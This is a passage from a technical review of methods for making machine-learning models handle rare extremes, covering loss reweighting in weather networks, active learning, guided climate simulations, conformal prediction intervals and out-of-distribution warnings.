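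Weights proportional to the inverse square root of the class size cancel this difference, so the network learns both distinctions at the same speed. The final fit is the same with or without weights. Weighting therefore helps only while the weighted network has learned the rare classes and the unweighted one has not.

Nobody has shown that this account carries over unchanged to regression, though the kernel result of Yu and colleagues on restoring learning speeds gives the idea some support. Its practical usefulness is also doubtful, because Zhai and colleagues cite large comparisons on real tasks in which reweighting methods did not clearly beat plain training even with early stopping.

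### Capped weights in a storm model

Weather models have far more training data than they can fit exactly, so reweighting should have a lasting effect on them. In *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested this on HRRRCast, a neural network that forecasts storms over the continental United States. It is trained on output from HRRR, the physics-based model that US forecasters use for the same purpose.

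The weighting applies only to hourly precipitation and radar reflectivity, a measure of how strongly rain and hail return a radar signal. More than 90 percent of the training values are low. The weight is 1 for common values and rises smoothly to 3 for rare ones, with the rise falling between roughly 4 and 10 standard deviations above average. For reflectivity, the rise begins at about 20 dBZ, the lower end of the range for storms.

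The tuning experiments compared different weights on a version with a 6-kilometre grid. They were scored with the fractions skill score, which compares the share of a small area forecast to exceed a threshold with the share observed to exceed it. False alarms and misses both lower the score, but small errors in position have little effect. Weighted versions scored better than the unweighted one at moderate and high thresholds, especially after the first few hours. A maximum weight of 3 was generally best for reflectivity, and maximum weights of 3 and 5 did about equally well for precipitation.

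The heavier weights made the forecasts less realistic. With a maximum weight of 5, the distribution of reflectivity 18 hours ahead was further from the reference than with a maximum of 3. Another formula, whose weights kept growing with intensity, produced unrealistically large reflectivity and rainfall. Weighting by the target would be expected to have this effect, because it raises forecasts even when the inputs do not justify it. Some short-range rainfall models use weights of up to 800, but Carpenter and colleagues deliberately kept theirs small.

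These tests are good evidence for modest weights because the score counts false alarms, but they are less informative about the most extreme storms. In the final version, which used a 3-kilometre grid, single forecasts of rain above 11.5 mm an hour became much worse after the first few hours. Comparisons between that version and HRRR cannot isolate the effect of the weights, because the grid, architecture and amount of training data also changed.

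Reweighting did not make the ensemble's uncertainty reliable either. For three-hour rainfall, the spread among its members was far smaller than the typical error, so the ensemble was overconfident.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the need for weights depends on how engineers choose the training data. Training only on areas around active storms exposes a network to many more intense values, so it may need little or no reweighting. This approach resamples the data by place and time, and it keeps the ordinary weather around each storm as well as the extremes.

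### Smaller errors but worse warnings

A test with another weather network, FourCastNet, had a much less favourable result. In *TailWeather*, Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026) built a global dataset that scores how unusual each day's weather was for its location. They then trained a small network to correct FourCastNet's temperature and wind forecasts, using the scores to give more weight to places and days with more extreme weather. They left FourCastNet itself unchanged.

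The correction reduced the typical error in seven-day wind speed forecasts by 30 to 55 percent. But the forecasts became worse at detecting extremes at every lead time, for every type of extreme tested and in every test year. Liu and colleagues measured detection with the Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index, which combines the share of extreme events detected with the rate of false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and random forecasts score 0. The largest drop was 0.45, for extreme wind one day ahead.

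Shrinking uncertain forecasts towards the average may explain the poorer detection, but it cannot explain the whole improvement in wind. If forecasts are unbiased and vary as much as the outcomes do, shrinking them reduces the typical error by at most 29 percent, even when they contain no information. FourCastNet's week-ahead winds were therefore probably biased or too variable, unless the correction used information that the original forecasts had not.

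Liu and colleagues did not establish the cause or train the same correction without weights, so an unweighted version might have been better or even worse at detecting extremes. It is also unclear whether the corrected forecasts still ranked dangerous days correctly. But the test shows that weighting extremes in the loss does not guarantee better warnings, even when the average error falls sharply.

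A different approach changes the model only for certain inputs. In *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified patterns in the internal values of Baguan, a global weather network, that contributed to its errors on typhoons. They then added a small correction that applies only where at least one of those patterns is active. In forecasts three days ahead, the mean absolute error for typhoons fell by 9.3 percent for sea-level pressure and 4.8 percent for near-surface wind, and accuracy for other variables hardly changed.

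The switch depends on the network's representation of the current weather, which is available at forecast time. It can therefore treat unusual inputs differently without raising forecasts for ordinary ones, which weights based on the target value cannot do. But the correction still learns from recorded typhoons, so it also lacks examples of stronger storms.

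## Trials of targeted data collection and simulated extremes

Reweighting can only use existing examples. Some researchers can create new ones by running a simulation or experiment that gives the true answer for any input they choose. Each answer may take hours of computing, so they have to decide which inputs are worth running.

### Choosing the next example

Active learning uses the model itself to make this choice, in a loop:

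1. Train the model on the examples collected so far.
2. Score a large number of candidate inputs.
3. Run the costly simulation or experiment for the candidate with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the training data and return to step 1.

Random sampling chooses points without scoring them. A common version, Latin hypercube sampling, divides the range of each input into equal slices and places one sample in every slice, so the samples cover each range evenly.

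Uncertainty sampling picks the candidate with the largest reported variance, σ²(x). This spreads effort over the whole input space, including inputs that almost never occur. It can also pick the same inputs repeatedly. In *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026), 20 measurements covered only 12.9 distinct inputs on average, and 4.7 of the 20 were at the upper end of the range.

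Likelihood-weighted sampling multiplies the variance by a weight:

a(x) = σ²(x)·w(x), where w(x) = p_x(x) / p_μ(μ(x))

Here p_x(x) is the probability density of the input in nature, μ(x) is the model's prediction, and p_μ is the density of predictions of that size across all natural inputs. The weight is large for a likely input with a rare predicted output. A candidate with an input density of 0.1 and an output density of 0.02 has a weight of 5, so with a variance of 0.4 it scores 2. Another candidate with a variance of 1 and a weight of 1 scores 1, although uncertainty sampling would choose it.

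### Pandemics, waves and ships

Pickering, Guth and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators*, tested this rule with ensembles of DeepONets, networks that take a whole function as input, such as the shape of a wave. They compared it with uncertainty sampling and Latin hypercube sampling, and also tried Gaussian processes in place of networks. There were three tasks:

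| Task | What varies | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 2 numbers that shape the infection rate | Number infected after 45 days |
| Rogue waves | 2 to 20 numbers that describe the starting wave | Highest point of the later wave |
| Ship stress | 10 numbers that describe the passing waves | Bending load on the hull over time |

Their measure of error compares the predicted distribution of outputs with the true one:

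e = ∫ |log₁₀ p_μ(y) − log₁₀ p(y)| dy

Because of the logarithm, errors in the tail still affect the score. Predicting a density of 10⁻⁸ where the truth is 10⁻⁶ adds as much error as predicting 0.001 where the truth is 0.1. But the score depends only on how often each output occurs, so a model could get the frequency of rogue waves right and still be wrong about which starting waves produce them.

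In the pandemic task, the loop started from three examples and closely matched the true distribution after 50 more. It never explored one region with very high infections because the inputs there were so improbable. Skipping such a region saves effort if the input probabilities are right, but if they come from past records and conditions have since changed, the loop may miss a region that now matters.

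The weighted rule also did best on the waves and the ship. With 20 inputs, the errors of the other two rules grew as they collected more data. The starting waves that the weighted rule selected looked unremarkable, mostly staying within two standard deviations of the average height, but they were close to an instability that could produce a rogue wave.

Pickering and colleagues describe the saving as a reduction from 10 million samples to about 100. The 10 million is roughly their estimate of how many simulations it would take to determine the true distribution with 20 inputs, not the number they ran. Their own runs on that problem used up to 5,000 training examples, so on those figures the saving is still about 2,000-fold. The ship task was also easier than a real search, because the loop chose from 3,000 completed simulations.

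The most surprising result was that ensembles of two networks did better than larger ones of up to 16, although the larger ensembles gave more consistent results from run to run. The variance of two predictions is a very noisy estimate. If the predictions are Gaussian, its typical error is 141 percent of the true variance, compared with 37 percent for 16 predictions. Pickering and colleagues compare the small ensemble to Thompson sampling, a method that acts on one randomly chosen plausible version of the model. Random errors in the reported uncertainty may therefore do little harm to the search, but this reasoning does not extend to errors that all members share.

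### When the model hides the region it needs to explore

The rule relies on the model for both the variance and the weight. Suppose the true output in some region is extreme, but every network in the ensemble predicts an ordinary value there. The weight might then be 0.5 and the variance 0.04, which gives a score of 0.02, a hundredth of the winning score in the earlier example. The loop would sample elsewhere, and without data from that region the networks would not improve there. The carbon ensembles show that this can happen with real networks, since their reported uncertainty levelled off or fell while their errors kept growing.

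Random sampling doesn't have this problem, but it is slow to find small regions. If the missed region holds 1 percent of the inputs, 300 random samples have about a 95 percent chance of landing in it at least once. If it holds one input in 10,000, the chance falls to about 3 percent.

Gong and Pan (2023), in *A generalized likelihood-weighted optimal sampling algorithm for rare-event probability quantification*, identified this weakness in the weighted rule and another that arises even when the model is perfect. If the output always rises with a single input, the density of outputs is p_x(x)/f′(x), where f′ is the slope. The weight is then f′(x), so it favours steep parts of the function instead of rare outputs. For the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the slope is 0.25 at x = 0 and about 0.018 at x = 4, so x = 0 gets about 14 times the weight of x = 4.

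Gong and Pan therefore raise the output density to a power t. With t = 2 and a standard Gaussian input, x = 4 instead gets about 15 times the weight of x = 0. A higher t is not always better, and they choose it by numerical tests.

To find regions that the model has missed, they add two more weights to the score. One uses the prediction plus α reported standard deviations in place of the prediction, and the other uses the prediction minus α standard deviations. Suppose a model predicts 1, an ordinary value, with a standard deviation of 2. With α = 2, the raised prediction is 5, and if 5 is a rare output, the candidate gets a large weight. In their tests, which included about 1,000 artificial functions and the rolling of a ship in random seas, the extended rule did better than the original.

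This is good evidence for Gaussian processes, which Gong and Pan used throughout. They argue that the model's variance is certain to be large wherever it misses a large output. That is doubtful even for a Gaussian process if its length scale is too long, and the carbon ensembles are a counterexample for networks. If the networks in the example give a standard deviation of 0.1, the raised prediction is only 1.2, which is too low for the safeguard to have any effect.

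Other precautions have less evidence behind them. *Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) recommends plain uncertainty sampling early, when researchers know little about the function, and later a rule weighted by the predicted value to narrow the search. Frequent retraining may also help, as it did for the atomic potential whose bias kept its simulations away from arrangements it needed to be trained on. Pickering and colleagues warn that their results come without guarantees and that their rule could fail on unforeseen problems.

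Experts also disagree about whether the loop needs some extremes in its starting data. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, write that without them, active learning explores at random until it happens to hit an extreme region. But Pickering, Sapsis and colleagues got similar errors on the 20-input wave problem whether or not the starting data contained extremes. Both could be right, because the model can follow outputs that rise gradually towards the extremes, while ordinary examples don't reveal extremes that occupy an isolated pocket.

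### Does targeting beat random sampling?

A fair test gives every sampling method the same number of simulations. *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* did this for models that predict a slope's factor of safety, which is the soil's strength divided by the strength needed to prevent a landslide. A value of 1 means the slope is about to fail. The researchers started with 300 simulated slopes and compared two ways of adding 300 more. One was Latin hypercube sampling. The other used a preliminary model to predict the safety factors of 200,000 candidates, from which the researchers picked slopes that would even out the distribution of safety factors.

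The table shows the typical error in the logarithm of the safety factor, on test slopes with natural frequencies:

| Model | Factor 0.5 to 1: evenly spread inputs | Factor 0.5 to 1: balanced outputs | Factor 1 to 2: evenly spread inputs | Factor 1 to 2: balanced outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.150 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.094 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.060 |

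Balancing improved predictions for the rare unstable slopes but worsened them for slopes with safety factors between 1 and 2, where engineers make most design decisions. It did not demonstrably improve predictions over the whole range from 0.5 to 2. The researchers also tried choosing from 22,000 slopes with known safety factors, so that the preliminary model's mistakes could not affect the selection. Even then, the error fell clearly only for the random forest.

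These models are combinations of decision trees, not neural networks, and the study did not test rules based on uncertainty. It does show why the budget matters, by describing an earlier project that reported much lower errors after active learning but had compared a model trained on 5,410 slopes with one trained on 300. It also cites a comparison on 16 benchmark problems in which active learning had no systematic advantage over evenly spread samples.

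Results for neural networks are mixed too. *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?* (2023) compared eleven methods on eight regression datasets. Random sampling often beat most of them when the researchers did not know the best settings in advance, as is normal for a new problem. *Active Learning for Neural PDE Solvers* (2024), a benchmark of networks that imitate physical simulations, found that active learning could make better use of data and especially reduced the worst errors.

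The time needed to compute the uncertainty estimate can also cancel the saving. In *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations* (2025), ensembles gave the most accurate predictions and the best coverage, but the loop took about 14 times as long as with a single network, or roughly two extra hours. Each true solution took 9 seconds to compute, so the extra time could have produced about 800 more, more than doubling the 750 examples the loop collected. Ensembles are more worthwhile when each solution takes hours.

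### Steering a climate model towards heat waves

Researchers can also use a network to guide a physical model towards extremes. Lancelin and colleagues' network got the frequency of heat waves wrong but ranked developing weather well, and they used that ranking to steer simulations in PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model.

They started 400 simulations on 2 July and looked for a very hot week beginning on 1 August. Every five days, the network forecast how hot that week would be in each simulation. In the later rounds, the algorithm stopped unpromising simulations and copied promising ones, with small random changes so that the copies would diverge. To keep the probabilities right, each copy counts for less than the original. If a simulation gets four copies, for example, each counts a quarter as much.

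The 400 guided simulations gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, judged against 50,000 ordinary simulations. Without guidance, 400 simulations gave reliable frequencies only for heat waves as rare as about once in 50 years. For heat waves that occur once in 10,000 years, the method generated examples more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. The gain in precision of the estimated probability was smaller over France, peaking at a factor of 25 and falling to 10 for the rarest events.

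The network's errors do less damage here than in active learning, because the physical model produces the weather and the counting rule corrects for the selection. A poor forecast mainly wastes computing time. But when the number of simulations is limited, selecting them poorly can still give misleading results. When the researchers selected simulations by current temperature instead of the network's forecast, the method found almost no heat waves more extreme than the 100-year event, which falsely suggested an upper limit.

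Lancelin and colleagues propose using the resulting collection of heat waves to train and test better networks. They did not retrain the network on these heat waves, so it is unknown whether doing so would improve its forecasts. A network trained this way would learn from PlaSim's simulated heat waves, which may differ from real ones.

### Turning an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) search for extreme storms with gradient descent. Instead of adjusting a network's weights, they keep the weather model fixed and adjust the starting weather until the forecast ends in the storm they want. The loss has three parts:

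J = (forecast − target)² + penalty for changing the starting weather + penalty for sudden jumps in the first hour

The example starts from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. The target was a deep storm near the place where Hurricane Sandy struck the US East Coast in 2012. After 1,000 rounds, small changes to the starting weather produced a storm that turned west two days later, as Sandy had. Its central pressure was 919 hPa, compared with Sandy's minimum of 940 hPa. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, which made it merge with a trough of low pressure to the west. The method also produced similar storms when started from four other hurricanes.

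Hakim and Agrawal stress that the method does not show how likely such a storm is. The storm's strength also depends on how heavily they penalized changes to the starting weather. With a penalty five times as large, the pressure fell only to about 940 hPa, and with no penalty it fell to 896 hPa. The trough was about as cold as any on record at nearby weather stations for the time of year, so the storm is probably near the limit of what is possible.

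Gradient descent may also exploit errors in the weather model, as an attacker does when altering an image to fool a classifier. Hakim and Agrawal ran their search on the coarsest version of NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a learned correction. This version cannot resolve a hurricane's core, and its ordinary forecast made Fiona more than 40 hPa too weak. It is reassuring that the finest version, with a different learned correction, still produced a 929 hPa storm from the same starting weather. Hakim and Agrawal list training data among the possible uses of these storms, but did not train a forecasting network on them. Anyone who did would have to decide how often to show them to the network, since the method does not estimate how likely each storm is.

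### Assuming the tail when no extremes exist

Chang and Sapsis developed extreme-event-aware learning for cases where the data contain no extremes and nobody can generate any. During training, the model must both fit the examples and produce outputs that follow an assumed distribution. That distribution might come from physical theory or from a separate set of outputs with no matching inputs. If neither is available, researchers can assume a standard distribution for extreme values and examine what events it would imply.

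They justify the method with a theorem about ordinary training. If extremes have a probability of at most δ, then n independent examples contain none with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 0.001, there is about a 90 percent chance that 105 examples include no extremes. Now suppose the model's total error on ordinary inputs, counting overestimates and underestimates with opposite signs, is at most a fraction C of its total error on extreme ones. The distance between the predicted and true distributions is then at least

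(1 − C)·|∫_E (y − ŷ) dμ|

where E is the set of extreme inputs, y and ŷ are the true and predicted outputs, and μ is the distribution of inputs. The distance is the least average amount by which one would have to shift outputs to turn one distribution into the other. It can't be smaller than the difference between the two averages, and the errors on ordinary inputs can cancel at most a fraction C of the error on the extremes. The theorem assumes that the model does badly on extremes, so it does not explain why that happens. It shows that the output distribution must then be wrong as well.

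Imposing the right distribution on a model's predictions corrects how often it predicts extremes, but not necessarily when. Suppose a river's records contain no great floods, and engineers assume that a flood above 50 mm occurs once every thousand days. A model could match that rate by predicting floods after heavy rain or after rapid snowmelt. Both versions could fit the ordinary days equally well, yet one would warn on the wrong days. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the model will also predict extremes at the wrong rate.

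Chang and Sapsis report good results on five problems after removing every extreme event from the training data. One problem used real rainfall and required the model to estimate fine detail from coarse maps. Here the remedy is part of training, so the tests show that it can improve a model's extremes. They provide less evidence about warnings, because the method is designed mainly to get the statistics right.

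### Rainfall records that were too weak

More examples do not help if the records understate the extremes. ERA5, on which most AI weather models train, has too much drizzle and too little heavy rain. At the 99th percentile, its rainfall across the islands of Southeast Asia is less than half that in IMERG, a dataset built from satellite observations.

In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model trained on satellite observations*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) retrained ECMWF's network AIFS with IMERG rainfall as its target and called the new model Laxmi. They kept the architecture, the loss and the other weather data the same, so the difference between the two models should come mainly from the rainfall records and the additional training.

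Laxmi forecast days with more than 50 mm of rain 68 percent as often as they occurred in IMERG, compared with about 30 percent for both AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Above 100 mm, the figures were 38 percent for Laxmi and 17 percent for the physics-based ensemble. These figures do not show whether the models forecast the rain in the right places, but in ten tropical storms that struck India, Laxmi detected more of the heavy rain, on average, without raising more false alarms. At thresholds of 50 and 100 mm, it gave the best probability forecast in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the other two models did so in 4 each.

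The reported uncertainty also improved. In one-day forecasts, the spread of Laxmi's ensemble was 83 percent of what it should have been given the size of its errors, compared with 50 percent for AIFS. Part of AIFS's overconfidence therefore seems to come from records in which rainfall varies too little.

All these tests used IMERG as the truth, which favours the only model trained on it. IMERG has biases, and a model that copied them would score well here. Ground radar and rain gauges would be a more independent test where they are available. Still, the result differs from that of Chalumeau and colleagues, who found that two networks kept cyclone winds close to ERA5's even after further training on other data. Replacing the rainfall target entirely may have worked better than adding a second source, although the studies also used different variables and datasets.

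Better records did not solve the problem of scarcity. Laxmi never forecast more than 300 mm of rain in a day, while the physics-based ensemble forecast about 10 percent of the observed number of such days. For the Indian storms, these two models each gave the best forecast five times at a threshold of 250 mm.

Combining simulations with records may improve predictions even for climates outside the records. In *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026) used a network that imitates climate models. It can generate thousands of years of weather with little computation, but it reproduces the climate models' errors in heavy rain. They retrained it briefly on historical data. To check the result, they used a detailed climate model in place of reality, so they knew the "true" future as well as the past. The retraining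 corrected heavy rainfall in both the historical climate and a much warmer one absent from training.

They then retrained the network on a reconstruction of real weather from 1950 to 2015. The network's projections suggest that rare, extreme rainfall may become more frequent with warming than most climate models indicate. If the reconstruction understates heavy rain, as ERA5 does, even these projections could be too low.

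## Trials of intervals and warnings for unfamiliar inputs

Even after reweighting and extra data, a model will make bad predictions on some rare inputs. Engineers can leave those predictions unchanged and try to attach intervals wide enough to contain the true values, or a warning that the input is unfamiliar.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction can put intervals with a chosen coverage around any model's predictions. The simplest version has four steps:

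1. Hold out n examples that play no part in training. These form the calibration set.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each one, and rank the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, find the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1) in the ranking, rounded up.
4. Give every new prediction an interval of plus or minus that error.

With 99 held-out days and a target of 90 percent, the method uses the 90th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 4 mm, a forecast of 12 mm becomes 12 ± 4 mm. The method assumes that a new day comes from the same source as the held-out days. The new day's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than 4 mm. The method works for both good and bad models, but bad models get wider intervals.

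The coverage guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of coverage for a single set. With a calibration set of 99 held-out days, actual coverage has a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

In conformalised quantile regression, a common variant, the model predicts a lower and an upper limit that vary with the input. The held-out errors determine how far to move both limits outwards or inwards, and this correction is the same for every input.

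### How average coverage hides failures on extremes

The earlier coverage example follows a general rule. If a share r of cases is extreme and the intervals cover a share c of them, the ordinary cases need a coverage of

(0.9 − r·c) / (1 − r)

for the total to be 90 percent. If 1 percent of cases are extreme and only 20 percent of those are covered, this is just 90.7 percent.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 mm on ordinary days and 6.6 mm on extreme ones. Conformal prediction would give every day an interval of about ±1.68 mm, which produces these coverages. Without any extreme days, the interval would be ±1.64 mm. The extreme days hardly widen it because few of the ranked errors come from them, and the size of an error beyond the chosen position has no effect.

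For classifiers, conformal prediction reports a set of possible classes instead of an interval. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) tested it on 15 datasets, with a target of including the right class in 90 percent of cases. In one dataset, where common cases outnumbered rare ones by 58 to 1, the sets met the target overall but contained the right class for fewer than 1 percent of the rare cases. Calibrating each class separately raised the rate for rare classes to an average of 92.2 percent across the datasets. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found the same problem in chemistry and recommends calibrating each class separately by default for imbalanced screening tasks.

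Calibrating separately by outcome is less suitable for regression. In the earlier Gaussian example, the ideal forecast's 90 percent intervals have the right coverage for every input but contain only 17 percent of outcomes that lie 4 standard deviations above average. As with errors, grouping cases by their inputs or by the forecast is fairer.

### Weather forecasts that adjust their own intervals

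Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, applied a version that keeps updating to three weather models: GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM. In its simplest form, it adds padding c to both ends of a 90 percent interval and updates the padding after each outcome:

new c = old c + η(miss − 0.1)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the padding adjusts. A miss raises the padding by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so the padding stays level when one forecast in ten misses.

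The researchers ran the procedure separately for each place, variable and lead time, on temperature and precipitation from 2022 to 2024. Average coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target in a matter of days, and a standard score for probability forecasts barely changed. Before the correction, coverage was worse for extremes (outcomes above the local 95th percentile for the date) than for all days together. The correction improved the average coverage of extremes in every case, but that coverage remained too low, especially for precipitation.

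Part of that gap is unavoidable because the test selects days by their outcome. In the Gaussian example, ideal 90 percent intervals would cover only about 69 percent of outcomes above the 95th percentile. The correction also lags because a five-day forecast can't be checked until five days after it is issued, so at the start of a heat wave the padding still reflects earlier weather. Asch and colleagues state that the theoretical guarantee does not apply to extremes.

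### Intervals that were too narrow at large strains

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, the material study mentioned earlier, simulated stretching tests on artery walls whose stiffness varied randomly between samples. Its intervals were too narrow at very large strains even after a conformal correction. The calibration data stopped at the same maximum strain as the training data.

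All the held-out errors came from smaller strains, so their ranking gave no information about errors at larger strains. More calibration samples from the same range would not have fixed this. The study recommends collecting data at the larger strains and retraining, and notes that the model's assumed form may also be partly wrong there.

The study also shows how easy it is to overestimate the size of a calibration set. Successive points on one stretching curve are strongly correlated, so the study ranks curves by their largest error instead of ranking individual points. One of its calibration sets had eight curves. With n independent errors, a finite interval can guarantee at most n/(n + 1) coverage, which is 89 percent for eight. Successive values in a river record are also correlated, so counting each one separately would overestimate the calibration set in the same way.

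### Aiming for coverage within sparse regions

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the right coverage at every input unless its intervals are too wide to be useful. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a common alternative, which is to guarantee coverage within groups of inputs. In *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction*, Berthier, Shokry and colleagues (2026) find such groups automatically. Their algorithm divides the input space into cells of similar training inputs, then calculates the interval for a new input using only held-out errors from that input's cell or nearby ones.

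A 90 percent interval needs at least nine held-out examples in the group to be finite, and many more to be dependable. The table applies the coverage distribution given by Pasche and colleagues to a region that holds 1 percent of the data:

| Held-out examples in the region | Standard deviation of actual coverage around 90% | Total calibration examples required |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 points | 900 |
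| 99 | 3 points | 9,900 |
| 999 | 1 point | 99,900 |

On ten datasets, the method reduced the average gap between actual and intended coverage by 14.8 percent and made intervals or class sets 3.0 percent larger. For California house prices, the gap fell from 3.50 to 3.15 percentage points. This measure weights each region by its number of test cases, so a region with 1 percent of the cases has little effect on it.

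When Berthier and colleagues cut the calibration sets of two small datasets to 20 examples, 90 percent of the intervals became infinite on one and 83 percent on the other. Adding more cells to each group made the intervals finite, but with 20 examples each group then contained the whole dataset. At the edge of the training range, the nearest cells with enough data also lie further inside the range, where errors are probably smaller, so intervals based on them may be too narrow. *SpeedCP* (2025), another local method, also has only weak guarantees where data are sparse.

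### Using a model of the errors

One can also model how the errors vary with the input, instead of dividing the data into groups. In *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) split the calibration set in two. They use one half to fit a Bayesian model, such as a Gaussian process, that predicts the distribution of errors at each input. They use the other half to choose which percentile of that distribution to use as the interval's width.

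Suppose the error model predicts an average error of 1 mm everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm in a dense region and 3 mm in a sparse one. If the predicted errors are roughly Gaussian and the method selects the 90th percentile, the intervals are ±1.6 mm in the dense region and ±4.8 mm in the sparse one. In a demonstration with a gap in the training data, ordinary conformal intervals stayed narrow across the gap, while the new ones widened.

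One version of the method was among the best on 12 of 13 real datasets, both for ordinary predictions and for predicted limits. The main score combines coverage and width over all test cases, so it is only indirect evidence about sparse regions. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. Whether an interval widens enough in a gap in the data depends on the Bayesian model's assumptions, such as its length scale.

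Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, combine estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty:

half-width = γ₁ × aleatoric + γ₂ × epistemic

The epistemic part comes from disagreement within an ensemble, and held-out data determine both constants. Suppose the noise estimate is 1 everywhere, the disagreement is 0.1 in a dense region and 1 in a sparse one, and the correct half-widths are 2 and 5, respectively. Scaling only the noise would give both regions the same width, while scaling only the disagreement would make the sparse region's interval ten times as wide as the dense region's. Multiplying the noise by γ₁ = 1.67 and the disagreement by γ₂ = 3.33, then adding them, gives the correct half-width in both regions.

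In simulations with 5,000 examples, intervals based on noise covered too few outcomes in sparse regions, while intervals based on disagreement became too wide there. Intervals based on both stayed close to the target coverage throughout. On 17 real datasets, intervals based on disagreement alone were 17.5 percent wider than the combined ones, but those from the best noise-based method were only 3 percent wider.

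Every calibration set had at least 150 examples, and Azizi and colleagues warn that smaller ones could give unreliable constants. A large set with few cases from sparse regions might have the same problem, because those cases show how much weight to give the ensemble's disagreement. *JUCAL* applies a similar two-part correction to classifiers. Neither correction can help if the ensemble's disagreement stops rising while the error grows, as it did for the strained carbon crystals.

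### Very high confidence

Flood protection may require 99.99 percent coverage, which ordinary conformal prediction can provide only with at least 9,999 held-out examples. Pasche and colleagues estimate the largest errors by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution, to errors above a high threshold u. If a share p of errors exceeds u, the error exceeded with probability α is

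u + (σ/ξ)·[(p/α)^ξ − 1]

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ how slowly it falls off. The estimate is sensitive to ξ. With u = 20, σ = 10, p = 5 percent and α = 0.01 percent, it is 143 if ξ is 0.2 and 202 if ξ is 0.3. The researchers therefore calculate a confidence interval for this value and use its upper end.

The researchers tested the method on one-day forecasts for the river Aare in Bern, using 10 years of data for calibration and the next 38 for testing. At the two highest confidence levels, ordinary conformal intervals were infinite. The new intervals were finite and met the target at every level for every forecasting model tested. At 99.99 percent, however, one would expect only 1.4 test days to exceed the limit, so the test could reveal only a large failure. They also left out data after 1999 because the distribution had shifted substantially, which can break the guarantee.

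Very high overall coverage also limits failures on rare inputs. If intervals miss a fraction α of all cases, they can miss at most a fraction α/r of a group that makes up a fraction r of those cases. For 90 percent intervals and a group that makes up 1 percent of cases, α/r is 10, so the intervals could miss the entire group. At 99.99 percent coverage, they can miss at most 1 percent of the group, but they will usually be very wide on ordinary days.

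### Warnings based on distance

A distance warning compares a new input with the training inputs. A simple version measures the distance to the nearest training example and raises an alarm if that distance is greater than it is for, say, 99 percent of ordinary held-out inputs.

The result depends on which features one uses and how one scales them. Suppose a new day has 50 mm of rain and a temperature of 12°C. One training day had 50 mm and 2°C, and another had 40 mm and 12°C, so both are 10 units from the new day. With rain in centimetres, the second training day is only 1 unit away, while the first is still 10 units away. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the effect of units, but still treats all variables as equally important.

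An input's distance from the training data can matter less than whether it differs in a way that affects the answer. *Exactness at Inference* describes an ensemble trained on 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, that calculated r exactly before fitting the rest of the function. Its error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at new angles, where points can be far from the training data in ordinary coordinates but have familiar values of r. At new values of r, the error rose to 4.88.

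Distance from the training data can be measured using the features in a network's last hidden layer. In Bonnasse-Gahot's tests, accuracy tended to rise with closeness to the training data in that layer, and the Bayesian treatment of the last layer relies on the same features. But this distance does not reflect extreme values of an input variable that the network has discarded.

Estimating the probability density of the inputs can also fail as a warning. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, cite evidence that generative models often assign high probability to simple inputs unlike their training data. They instead build the warning into the forecasting model, which turns random noise into a forecast in small steps, usually along a nearly straight path. During training, they also give the model altered inputs from just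 outside the valid range and penalise it unless the path for these inputs bends or changes speed. An unusually bent path then serves as the warning.

The researchers report effective detection in several tests, including temperature forecasting. However, the method needs artificial examples of invalid inputs. A record storm is a valid input, so an alarm trained on altered inputs may not detect it.

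### Inputs that are far away but predictable

Distance warnings are based on the assumption that predictions far from the training data are uncertain. *Exactness at Inference* tests this with the chirp sin(x² + y²), a wave whose ripples get closer together farther from the centre. The paper's six networks failed on this function in the earlier comparison. With u = x² + y², the training data cover u from 1 to 4.84, and the test points lie beyond that, up to u = 16, a distance of 4 from the origin.

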